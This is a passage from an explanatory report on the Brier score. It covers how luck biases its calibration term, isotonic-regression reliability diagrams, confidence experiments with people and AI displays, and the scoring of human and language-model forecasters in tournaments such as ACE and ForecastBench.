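Suppose respondent A answered another hundred questions, again with a 60% chance of being right on each and rating each answer 60%. A's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so it would fall between about 0.22 and 0.26 95% of the time. In Hoessly's simulations with evenly spread chances, the middle 95% of scores for perfect predictions ran from 0.144 to 0.190 with 300 patients and from 0.154 to 0.179 with 1,000.

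Luck can even make perfect predictions score worse than a forecast that gives every patient the event's overall frequency in the sample. In Hoessly's simulations with 300 patients and true chances spread evenly between 0% and 20%, this happened in 6% of runs. For osteoporosis, it happened in 1.9% of runs. Samples of this size are common, and in a review that Hoessly cites, a quarter of clinical prediction models had 353 patients or fewer.

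When two forecasters assign probabilities to the same events, much of the luck affects both scores, so it makes more sense to look at the difference between the scores than at each one alone. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* recommends calculating a confidence interval for this difference and declaring no winner if the interval includes zero.

The calibration term has a more awkward problem, because luck pushes it in one direction on average. Take a perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers at 70% confidence. She will get exactly seven right only about 27% of the time. Otherwise there is a gap between her confidence and her hit rate, and squaring it always gives a positive number. The expected squared gap is the variance of her hit rate:

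0.7 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.021

A typical gap is therefore about 14 points, even for a perfectly calibrated person. With a hundred answers at 70%, the expected squared gap falls to 0.0021.

Using more confidence levels makes the problem worse, because each level then has fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated person gives twenty answers at each of 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, her expected calibration term is about 0.008, nearly as large as the 0.01 that D got from 10 points of real overconfidence.

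This bias does not affect the Brier score itself. For the ten answers at 70%, the expected score is 0.21, the same value the identity for honest ratings gives. The expected within-level variance is 0.189 instead of 0.21, and the missing 0.021 appears in the calibration term.

*A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) shows that Murphy's formula overestimates the calibration term, underestimates the uncertainty term, and can err in either direction on the resolution term. It also shows that no split into these three terms can be completely unbiased, and proposes one with smaller biases.

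To correct the calibration term for luck, the researcher subtracts h(1 − h)/(n − 1), where n is the number of answers at a confidence level and h is the observed hit rate. On average, this quantity equals the squared gap that luck alone would produce. If the person above gets exactly seven out of ten right, her gap is 0 and the correction is 0.21/9 = 0.023, so her calibration term is −0.023. Corrected values can be negative because they must average zero for a calibrated person. A level with only one answer cannot be corrected, because n − 1 is then zero.

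Siegert derived approximate formulas for the sampling variance of all three terms, with and without the bias correction. Researchers can use them to report how uncertain a calibration term is. Few of the studies described so far report this uncertainty.

### Bins and isotonic regression

Statistical models give ratings such as 71.3%, and hardly any two are the same, so researchers usually group them into bins, for example ten of equal width. The result can depend on the bins, as it can with expected calibration error.

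Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted hit rates against stated probabilities for 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger. Plots of the same forecasts with nine, ten and eleven bins looked very different, and the one with ten bins had a sharp spike at about 25%. A researcher who tried several numbers of bins could choose the plot that looked best.

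*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (2021) presents an alternative that lets the data determine the bins. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the hit rates that best fit the outcomes without ever falling as the rating rises. The calculation starts with each rating in its own group, ordered from lowest to highest. Whenever a group has a higher hit rate than the next one up, the two merge, until the hit rates no longer fall anywhere.

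The five quiz answers from the start of the report show the steps. In order of confidence, they are 50% (wrong), 60% (right), 70% (right), 80% (wrong) and 90% (right), so the hit rates start as 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The answer at 70% has a higher hit rate than the one at 80%, so they merge into a group with a hit rate of 1/2. The answer at 60% has a higher hit rate than this group, so it joins and raises the group's hit rate to 2/3. The final hit rates are 0 for the answer at 50%, 2/3 for the middle three and 1 for the answer at 90%.

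The researcher then scores the answers three times, as in Siegert's interpretation of Murphy's terms.

| Confidence used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0.230 |
| Hit rates from isotonic regression | 0.133 |
| Overall accuracy, 60% | 0.240 |

The calibration term is 0.230 − 0.133 = 0.097. The resolution, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call discrimination, is 0.240 − 0.133 = 0.107. If each rating had instead counted as its own level, every hit rate would have been 0 or 1, and the calibration term would have been 0.230, the entire Brier score.

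When people use only a few confidence levels and their hit rates never fall as confidence rises, isotonic regression gives the same terms as Murphy's formula. This is true of all four respondents in the earlier tables but not of Yates's second market analyst, whose stocks rise only when he gives them the lower rating. Isotonic regression merges his two groups into one with a hit rate of 50%, so his resolution is 0 instead of the maximum, 0.25, and his calibration term is 0.315 instead of 0.565. Someone using this method to look for hidden information in his ratings would miss it completely.

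For the rain forecasts in Niamey, the method gives these results.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Past rainfall frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model using only data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

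The statistical model scores 0.026 better than the corrected ensemble, and nearly all of the difference comes from resolution rather than calibration. The original ensemble has the worst score, worse even than forecasting the overall frequency of rain every day, but it separates wet days from dry ones better than the corrected version does. A forecaster who chose between the two ensembles by Brier score would get better calibration but lose some information about which days will be wet.

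Isotonic regression removes the arbitrary choice of bins but not the effect of luck. It fits the hit rates to the same outcomes it then uses for scoring, which makes the middle score in the calculation too low and both the calibration term and the resolution too high. For a person who gives all ten answers at 70%, there is only one group to fit, and the expected calibration term is still 0.021.

Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the line of perfect calibration. They simulate new outcomes many times as if every stated probability were correct, repeat the regression each time, and mark the range that contains 90% of the results. A curve well outside the band is evidence of real miscalibration.

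Such a band is wide on short tests. A calibrated person who gives ten answers at 70% confidence gets between five and nine right about 92% of the time. Someone whose 70% answers each have only a 55% chance of being right falls in the same range about 74% of the time, so ten answers usually won't reveal 15 points of overconfidence.

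## Experiments in which people rate their confidence in their own answers

In a calculated example, the effects of overconfidence and good sorting on the Brier score can cancel out exactly. Experiments can show whether this also happens in real groups of people, if the researchers report the parts of the score as well as the total.

### The same score in China, Japan and the United States

In the late 1970s, Lawrence Phillips and George Wright found that people from several Asian groups were more overconfident than British people about their answers to general-knowledge questions. They compared only calibration, so they could not tell whether the Asian groups did better in some other respect.

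Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, measured the other parts of the Brier score too. Participants chose between two answers to each question, such as whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. The 62 participants in Beijing were mostly psychology students, and the 44 Americans were students at the University of Michigan. The researchers compared the groups on 29 questions that both answered. In a second study, 92 students at Hokkaido University in Japan answered 75 questions, some about Japan.

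| Measure | China | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score over all answers | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.220 |
| Median Brier score | 0.221 | 0.209 | 0.212 |
| Median accuracy | 69.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Median calibration term | 0.068 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| Median bias | +0.134 | +0.084 | +0.072 |
| Median resolution | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Median slope (confidence when right minus confidence when wrong) | 0.117 | 0.099 | 0.089 |

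Yates and colleagues calculated each measure for every person and then took the group's median, so the parts in a column don't add up to the score.

The Brier scores of the three groups did not differ reliably. The Chinese group was clearly more overconfident than the other two, but it was better than the American group at giving higher ratings to right answers. Its calibration term was reliably worse than the Japanese group's and almost reliably worse than the American group's. The Japanese and American groups did not differ reliably on any measure.

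Pooling all of a group's answers gives components that add up to the group's Brier score, and shows why the Chinese and American scores were so close.

| Group | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.0289 | 0.0205 | 0.2174 | 0.2258 |
| United States | 0.0141 | 0.0126 | 0.2189 | 0.2204 |

Miscalibration added 0.0148 more to the Chinese group's Brier score than to the American group's. Better resolution offset 0.0079 of that difference and slightly more right answers offset 0.0015, so the Chinese group's score was 0.0054 higher (worse) overall.

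If each group's ratings were replaced by its hit rates, the Chinese group would score 0.197 and the American group 0.206, so the order would reverse. The Chinese group's ratings would therefore be more useful to someone who could correct them using a record of past answers, but the two groups' ratings would be about equally useful if taken at face value.

About half of the Chinese group's miscalibration (the calibration term of its Brier score) came from answers rated 100% certain. The group gave this rating to 47.7% of its answers, and about 83% of those were right. The wrong ones made up 8.3% of all the group's answers but contributed more than a third of its Brier score.

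Chance can inflate the medians for individuals, because each person's calibration and resolution terms come from only 29 answers spread over as many as six confidence levels. A perfectly calibrated person who used all six levels would have an expected calibration term of about 0.033 from chance alone. A person whose ratings were unrelated to correctness would have an expected resolution of about 0.038, which is almost the American median. Chance has little effect on the pooled figures, which come from more than a thousand answers per group.

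Yates and colleagues knew about part of this problem because Sarah Lichtenstein had told them that both terms tend to shrink as people answer more questions. This would have made the Japanese students, who answered 75 questions, look better calibrated than they were. The researchers therefore drew two separate sets of 29 questions from the 75, calculated each student's measures on both sets and averaged them.

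It is less clear that the differences have anything to do with nationality. The Chinese participants took part as an exercise in a course on judgment and saw the questions as a group on an overhead projector. The Americans were paid and worked through a booklet at their own pace. The Japanese results don't fit Wright's suggestion that Westerners think in degrees of certainty and Asians in absolutes. Yates and colleagues guessed that Chinese society might reward knowing the answer more than stating one's certainty accurately, but they left this for others to test.

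They checked whether the overconfidence carried over to a different task. Another 60 Chinese and 54 American students gave ranges for 20 quantities, such as the length of the Yangtze or a coming day's temperature. The true value should have fallen outside their widest ranges 2% of the time, but it did so 66% of the time for the Chinese students and 48% for the Americans. This task has no Brier score and can't show whether the Chinese students were again better at sorting.

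### A lower score after seeing an AI's probabilities

Yates and colleagues compared different people. A similar question arises when the same people's scores fall after training, since they may have become better calibrated, better at the task, or both. The average score of Parmar and Thomas's students fell as their storm displays improved, but that fall does not show which of these changes occurred.

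*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells. They gave the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the cells were blasts, and the participants knew this.

Participants first studied 40 examples, then judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. In a second phase of 100 cells, they saw an AI's prediction after each judgment instead of the right answer. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no help or feedback. The researchers compared the first phase with the 120 cells in the last phase that participants had not seen before.

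The AI was an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. Its probabilities were too cautious for that accuracy because it was trained on human probability judgments. One group of 100 people saw these original probabilities. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four fifths of the cells. The third group saw only the word "blast" or "non-blast".

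People rated an event instead of their own answers, so the uncertainty term is 0.25 for everyone, however much they know. Anything they learn about cells shows up in the resolution term.

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration term fell by 0.020 from 0.063 (plausible range for the fall 0.011 to 0.030), and its resolution rose by 0.010 from 0.058. The implied Brier score therefore fell from about 0.255 to 0.225, and two thirds of that fall came from calibration. The figures are approximate, partly because the researchers pooled ratings into five broad bins.

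People also improve with practice, so a comparison with the other groups better shows what the cautious display added. With the cautious display, the calibration term fell by 0.021 more than in the group that saw only words, and resolution rose by 0.006 more. Compared with the group that saw the recalibrated display, the differences were 0.026 and 0.008. In both comparisons, calibration accounts for a little over three quarters of the extra gain. The differences in resolution were too small to distinguish from zero.

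These novices became only a little better at recognising blasts, though the fall in their total Brier score alone could suggest a larger improvement. If any rating above 50% counts as an answer of "blast", their accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points from 70%, while the other two groups improved by about 3 points each.

Their ratings changed most in how extreme they were. At the start, almost half of all ratings were at most 10% or at least 90%. In the group that saw the cautious display, this fell to under 40%. The researchers also fitted a curve relating each rating to the actual chance that the cell was a blast. Based on the slope of the average curve, a rating of 90% corresponded to a chance of about 65% before this group saw the AI and about 77% afterwards.

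People can become less extreme by pulling every rating towards 50%, or by learning which cells are hard and being cautious about those. The researchers tried to separate these by recalibrating everyone's ratings before comparing the two phases. This undoes any uniform pull towards 50%, so any remaining gain must come from matching confidence to particular cells. That gain was tiny, and no larger for people who had seen probabilities than for those who had seen only words.

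So the participants took on the AI's general level of caution without learning where to be cautious. This helped because novices start out too extreme. A learner who was already too cautious would presumably have done better with the other display. The experiment had only one session, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

The Brier score would also have been a bad guide to which display to use. The recalibrated display had a calibration term of 0.005, against 0.036 for the original. Because the two versions agreed on which cells were more likely to be blasts, the recalibrated one must have had the better Brier score by roughly 0.03, but people learned nothing about calibration from it.

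### Overestimating a test score while using ChatGPT

Many experiments never calculate a Brier score but report findings that readers easily confuse with one. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had 246 people answer 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test and required them to send ChatGPT at least one message per question. After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many questions they had got right.

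A second study repeated this with 245 people and added a group of 207 who worked without ChatGPT. The researchers promised both groups extra money for accurate estimates.

| Measure | Study 1, with ChatGPT | Study 2, with ChatGPT | Study 2, without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 20 | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated right answers | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |
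| Mean confidence when right | 82 | 86 | 78 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 77 | 83 | 73 |
| ROC area | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People overestimated how well they had done. Separately, the ROC area shows that their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, which is 0.50. If everyone in the first study had moved the slider 16 points lower each time, the average rating would have matched their accuracy, but the ROC area would still have been 0.62.

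The results for individuals support the same conclusion. In the first study, the correlation between a person's ROC area and the size of their overestimate was 0.03. In the second it was −0.16 for the group with ChatGPT, so people whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones overestimated a little less, but ROC area explained less than 3% of the variation in overestimates. People who said they had more technical knowledge of AI overestimated more in both studies (correlations of 0.21 and 0.20). They also had a reliably lower ROC area, but only in the second study.

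The second study also weakens the idea that ChatGPT causes the overestimate. People without ChatGPT overestimated by 3.91 questions and people with it by 3.82, and there was no clear difference in the study's statistical model. The first study had no group without ChatGPT. It used 3,543 people from earlier research for comparison, and in a model fitted to both samples, the bias was about twice as large for the ChatGPT users. Aalto University's notice announcing the article's publication in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2025 is headlined *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

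The slider was not labelled in percentages, so one person's "unsure" may mean 50% while another's means 20%, the chance of guessing right among five options. If we read the slider as a percentage anyway, Yates's split of the Brier score gives a rough estimate of what the score would have added for a person with the first study's averages.

- The variance of the outcomes is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.228.
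- Mean confidence is 81% and accuracy 65%, so the squared bias is about 0.025.
- Confidence is 5.5 points higher on right answers, so twice the covariance is 2 × 0.055 × 0.228, also about 0.025.

The penalty for overconfidence and the credit for sorting cancel almost exactly, so apart from a further amount for how much the ratings vary, this person scores almost the same as someone equally accurate who always says 65%. The total score alone would not have shown either of the study's main findings about confidence.

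For the second study, the same calculation gives 0.241 with ChatGPT and 0.298 without, again leaving out the variance of the ratings. Nearly half of the 0.057 difference comes from the uncertainty term, because people using ChatGPT got more answers right, though the common reading of these scores is that people judged themselves much better when they used ChatGPT.

The rest comes from the slider ratings, which were about 18 points too high with ChatGPT and 27 points too high without it. People's single estimates of their total score show no such difference. Without ChatGPT, their ratings add up to about 15 right answers, but they said 13.6 when asked for a total. A study that used only the ratings would therefore have reached a different conclusion about ChatGPT than one that used only the single estimates.

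### When a single estimate stands in for insight

Kruger and Dunning's claim that the worst performers lack insight rests on single estimates, so Fleming and Lau proposed comparing the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ between more and less skilled people.

*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 151 students and graduates. Participants solved 48 puzzles by finding the missing piece of a pattern, then solved 90 more and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each one. At the end they estimated their overall performance. The researchers used the first 48 puzzles to measure skill independently of luck on the other 90. If they had measured skill on the same 90 puzzles, someone who was unlucky on them would have looked both unskilled and prone to overestimate.

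The worst performers did overestimate themselves most. But the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was unrelated to performance, and poor performers were appropriately less confident than good ones. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that differences in the scores themselves accounted for nearly all of the pattern. If everyone gives a similar, fairly high estimate of their own score, the estimates of the people with the lowest scores will be furthest off. They also note that an accurate estimate can be a lucky guess.

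Ratings from 1 to 4 suit this analysis, which needs only their order, but they could not have produced a Brier score.

Comparing averages over a few answers is even less informative. In *Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task* (Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald, 2026), 100 people identified the emotion in 18 recorded sentences, three for each of six categories, and rated their confidence from 0 to 6. The paper's "calibration index" is 1 minus the gap between a person's accuracy and mean confidence, after confidence is rescaled to 0–1. For fear, mean confidence was 0.34, accuracy was 0.57, and the index averaged 0.74.

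Luck alone could produce an error of about 23 points when each person hears only three clips. A listener who has a 57% chance of getting each clip right and reports exactly 57% confidence would average about 0.76 on the index, an error of 24 points, because they can get only 0, 1, 2 or 3 clips right. The index therefore hardly distinguishes poor calibration from luck.

### Ratings before and after an answer

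In the studies above, people rated each answer after giving it. In *Metacognition about the past and future*, Stephen Fleming and three co-authors compared such ratings with predictions made beforehand, using both the ROC area and the Brier score.

On each of 200 trials, participants saw two circles full of dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. They then rated their confidence from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. Before every fifth trial, they also predicted how likely they were to get it right. The researchers set the difficulty separately for each person and then kept it constant. The 39 people in the analysis got about 67% right on trials with and without a prediction.

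The researchers wanted both measures because sensible predictions in this task can still have an ROC area no better than chance. Every trial was equally hard, so a person who knew she got 67% right could do no better than predict 67% every time. She would be perfectly calibrated, but her ROC area would be 0.50, the same as that of someone with no idea how well she was doing. Her Brier score would be 0.221, the best anyone could expect without advance information about individual trials.

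The total Brier score has the opposite weakness. A person who rates her answers afterwards and can partly tell the right ones from the wrong ones (a resolution of 0.01), but is 10 percentage points overconfident at every level, would also score 0.221. The researchers therefore reported bias, calibration and discrimination separately, and measured discrimination with a version of resolution that corrects for how many confidence levels a person uses.

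People were overconfident both before and after answering. The amount of overconfidence did not differ reliably between the two ratings, and people who were more overconfident in one tended to be more overconfident in the other (a correlation of 0.43). But the ROC area was no different from 0.50 for predictions and clearly higher for ratings made afterwards, when people could draw on what they had just seen and how quickly they had decided.

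The calibration term was also worse for predictions, even though the bias was about the same. One likely reason is that people didn't make the constant prediction that would have served them best. Their predictions rose and fell with the confidence they had reported over the previous few trials. When ratings carry no information about correctness, the hit rate is the same at every level, and

calibration term = bias² + variance of the ratings

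Every swing in the predictions therefore made calibration worse without showing up in the signed bias.

Another possible reason is luck. Each person's calibration term was based on 40 ratings for predictions but 160 for ratings made afterwards. For a perfectly calibrated person who used all six levels, luck alone would add about 0.024 to the term for predictions and 0.006 to the term for later ratings. The researchers corrected their measure of discrimination for this kind of effect, but the calibration formula they give has no such correction. Yates and colleagues had avoided the problem by comparing sets of equal size.

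The analysis also left out four people because their predictions barely varied, which makes the ROC area impossible to estimate properly. Some of them may have been following the best available strategy.

### Paying people by their Brier score

Fleming and his co-authors paid people by a rule that rewards honest ratings. The computer drew a random number from 1 to 100. If the person's confidence was higher than that number, she won a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. Otherwise she entered a lottery whose percent chance of winning was the number drawn. If p is her confidence and s is her chance of being right, both as fractions, her expected reward is 2ps − p². AI researchers later derived the same reward for training language models, as a point for a correct answer minus the Brier score.

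The Brier score is strictly proper, but miscalibrated ratings reduce a participant's pay very little. A person who is 10 percentage points overconfident on every answer loses an average of 0.01 points per rating. At €0.15 a point, that comes to about 30 cents over 200 ratings, in a session that paid €19.70 on average.

In the blood-cell experiment, each participant's chance of winning $4 was 1 minus their Brier score in the final phase. The group with the cautious display began with a calibration term of 0.063, which would lower that chance by about 6 percentage points and expected winnings by about 25 cents. The instructions explained that greater certainty would help if the answer was right and hurt sharply if it was wrong, and participants saw the correct answers for 100 cells before they saw the AI's output. The two groups that then saw the recalibrated probabilities or only the classifications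 were no better calibrated at the end than at the start.

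## Records of forecasts about real events

For forecasts of events, as explained earlier, the uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happen and not on what the forecaster knows. A meteorologist and a beginner who forecast rain for the same thirty days have equal uncertainty terms, so any difference between their Brier scores must come from the other two terms:

difference in Brier score = difference in calibration term − difference in resolution

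This makes the comparison fair, because neither forecaster had easier questions, but the total score still doesn't separate calibration from resolution. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that if two forecasters have the same total score, neither can be better on both.

Comparing models on the same questions also reduces the effect of luck. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six language models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The models saw only the question and could not search for news. On the more recent questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 (plausible range 0.173 to 0.193) and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). These ranges overlap, but on the questions both models answered, Opus 4.6 was worse by 0.009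 on average, with a plausible range of 0.001 to 0.017, which excludes zero.

### The Brier skill score

Comparing forecasters who face different events requires some allowance for how predictable the events were. Meteorologists often use the Brier skill score:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of a reference forecast)

The reference is usually a forecast that takes little skill, such as giving the local frequency of rain as each day's forecast. The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that do as well as the reference, and negative for forecasts that do worse.

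Suppose it rains on 5% of days in a desert town and on 50% of days in a coastal town.

| | Desert town | Coastal town |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for always stating the local frequency | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Local forecaster's Brier score | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Local forecaster's skill score | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The desert forecaster has a much lower Brier score, but she has barely improved on saying 5% every day.

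When the reference is the overall frequency of the events, its Brier score is the uncertainty term, so Murphy's formula gives

Brier skill score = (resolution − calibration term) / uncertainty term

The skill score therefore adjusts for the uncertainty term but still combines calibration with resolution. It would be 0 for both A and B in the earlier tables.

On the recent Polymarket questions, always stating the share that resolved "yes" would have given a Brier score of about 0.216. Relative to this reference, the four Claude models had skill scores of 0.11 to 0.15, and the smallest model, Qwen 7B, had −0.08. The reference is a little harder to beat because it uses the share of "yes" outcomes, which nobody knew in advance.

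Pooling forecasts from different places can give a positive skill score to someone who has no skill in any one of them. Suppose someone forecasts for both towns on equal numbers of days and always gives each town's average chance of rain, 5% in the desert and 50% on the coast. Their skill score in each town is 0. Across both towns it rains on 27.5% of days, so a reference forecast of 27.5% scores 0.199, while this person scores 0.149. Their pooled skill score is 0.25, and all of it comes from knowing which town is in the desert.

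### Choosing questions and answering late

In most tournaments people can skip questions, so their average Brier scores depend on which events they chose, as *An IRT forecasting model* notes. The effect can be large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on Li and colleagues' weather questions and 0.195 on their sports questions. That gap is more than seven times the one between the two Opus models. If two people had these same abilities, the one who answered only weather questions would look like a far better forecaster than the one who answered only sports questions.

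One remedy is item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. Another is to reward people for answering more questions. Metaculus, a forecasting site, scores each forecast against others' forecasts on the same question and ranks competitors by their total score. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI programs, one program's average score would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 of 297 questions and finished 41st.

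Timing also affects the score, because later forecasts can use more news. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared prediction-market prices at two dates for 3,175 questions. The Brier score was 0.0843 for the earlier prices and 0.0767 for prices ten days later.

Suppose two people forecast an election over 100 days. One gives the eventual winner a 70% chance for 99 days and 95% on the last. The other forecasts only on the last day, also at 95%. Averaged over the days when each had a forecast, the first person's Brier score is 0.089 and the second's is 0.0025, although they agreed on the only day that both made a forecast.

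Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, avoided this by requiring every team to forecast every open question every day. The organisers averaged each question's daily scores and then averaged across questions, so a question that stayed open for months counted no more than one that closed in a week.

### The Good Judgment Project

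The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of people to forecast in the IARPA tournaments. A typical question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Each year the project named the top 2% "superforecasters" and grouped them in teams. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that the superforecasters became more accurate in the following years. If luck had put them in the top 2%, their scores should have moved back towards the average.

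Superforecasters reportedly had Brier scores roughly 30% better than those of US intelligence analysts on the same questions. Because the questions were the same, the gap must come from calibration, resolution or both, but the total scores don't show which.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that superforecasters have an expected calibration error of 0.03 to 0.05 and Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.20. If the gaps between confidence and hit rate are about the same size at every confidence level, the calibration term of the Brier score is only 0.001 to 0.0025. Nearly all of the score would then come from uncertainty that the forecasters failed to resolve, and better calibration could hardly improve it.

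Superforecasters also made finer distinctions on the probability scale, which suggests better resolution. Mellers and colleagues separately measured what they call discrimination, the distance between the numbers people assigned to the phrases "almost certain" and "almost impossible". But someone could assign very different numbers to these phrases without being able to tell which events will happen.

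### Calibration and resolution across mixed topics

Murphy's formula works well for rain forecasts, where every question has the same form. In a tournament with questions about elections, wars and share prices, the wording of the questions affects the values of the formula's terms.

The wording of questions can change a forecaster's resolution and skill score without changing her Brier score. Suppose she says 90% on ten questions, nine of which resolve "yes", and 10% on another ten, one of which does. Her calibration term is 0, her resolution is 0.16 and the uncertainty term is 0.25, so her Brier score is 0.09. If the organisers had worded the second ten questions the other way round, asking whether a government will survive instead of whether it will fall, she would have said 90% on all twenty, and eighteen would have resolved "yes". Her Brier score would still be 0.09, but her resolution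 would be 0 and the uncertainty term 0.09. Her skill score against the overall frequency would fall from 0.64 to 0, although she had made the same predictions about the same events.

Merkle and Hartman solve this by averaging over the possible wordings. They repeatedly shuffle the order of each question's possible outcomes at random, calculate Murphy's terms each time and average the results. Questions in their data had between two and five possible outcomes, so they add outcomes with probability 0 to questions with fewer than five, which leaves the Brier score unchanged. They also weight the daily forecasts so that every question counts equally.

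The method was applied to four unnamed forecasting systems from ACE. Each had made daily forecasts on the same 76 questions, 8,968 in all. The scores use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, and the terms were calculated from forecasts rounded to the nearest 10%.

| System | Brier score before rounding | Brier score after rounding | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
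| 1 | 0.353 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.321 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.769 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.769 |
| 4 | 0.349 | 0.351 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.769 |

System 2 has the best Brier score but ranks third on calibration, while System 4 ranks first on calibration and third on the score. System 1 has the worst score and calibration but the best resolution. Replacing each system's forecasts with its hit rates would move System 1 from last place to first, with a Brier score of 0.162 against 0.172 for System 2.

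These differences are partly noise. The plausible range for the difference in calibration between Systems 2 and 3 is −0.009 to 0.038, and this range reflects only the shuffling of outcomes, not luck in which events happened. The sample is also small, at 76 questions. If a system keeps an unusual forecast on one question for weeks, every day at that confidence level has the same outcome, which inflates both the calibration term and the resolution.

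### What rounding costs

Rounding raised the Brier score of all four systems. The loss was 0.001 or 0.002 for three of them and 0.006 for System 1.

Suppose a forecaster always states the true chance of an event, and the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If she instead sorts her forecasts into bands of equal width and states the middle of each band, her expected Brier score on the modern scale rises by the square of the band's width divided by 12.

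| Number of bands | Added to the Brier score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.0093 |
| 2 (25% or 75%) | 0.0208 |

She stays perfectly calibrated because events in each band happen at the rate given by its midpoint, so she loses only resolution. On the scale from 0 to 2, using ten bands would worsen her score by about 0.0017, close to the loss for three of the ACE systems.

According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), earlier research found that typical forecasters tended to use multiples of 10%, while superforecasters were the most likely to use single percentage points. Finer numbers improve a score only if the forecaster knows enough to choose between them.

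Coarse rounding can also make forecasts look better calibrated. When Merkle and Hartman rounded System 2's forecasts to the nearest 10% instead of the nearest 5%, its calibration term and resolution both fell by about 0.02.

### Adjusting scores for difficulty

ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems predict events, releases 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half are automatically generated from data such as share prices. The organisers first ranked forecasters by ordinary Brier scores, which worked while people and AI models answered the same questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that they changed the method when newer models began to answer different ones. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula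 for a single question:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

The difficulty of a question from a prediction platform is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. For the other questions, difficulty comes from a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster's effect and a question's effect, both estimated from all forecasters' scores.

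Suppose one forecaster scores 0.06 on questions where the market scored 0.05, and another scores 0.18 on questions where the market scored 0.20. If the average difficulty is 0.10, their adjusted scores are 0.11 and 0.08, so the second forecaster ranks higher despite having three times the Brier score.

Dominus reports that the organisers tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ability they knew. The rank correlation with true ability was 0.91 for the adjusted score, 0.78 for the Brier skill score and 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

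The adjustment gives forecasters too much credit for answering hard questions. It subtracts the market's whole score, but Dominus found that when the market's score on a question is worse by 1 unit, the average forecaster's score is worse by only about two thirds of a unit. Correcting for this would change the superforecasters' margin over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

The average difficulty causes a different problem, because it changes as new questions resolve. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has published the Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues define as 1 minus the square root of the score, written as a percentage. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they made their forecasts in July 2024 and never changed them. The average difficulty of the question pool had risen by 37%, which raised everyone's adjusted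 score and so lowered the index.

The change also affects ratios between scores. In April, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, converted the index back into Brier scores in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It reported 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, and described the AI's error as about 50% larger. With the average difficulty from August, the same gap of 0.02 would make the AI's error only about a third larger. The superforecasters' unadjusted Brier score was 0.083 on the 57 market questions that had resolved.

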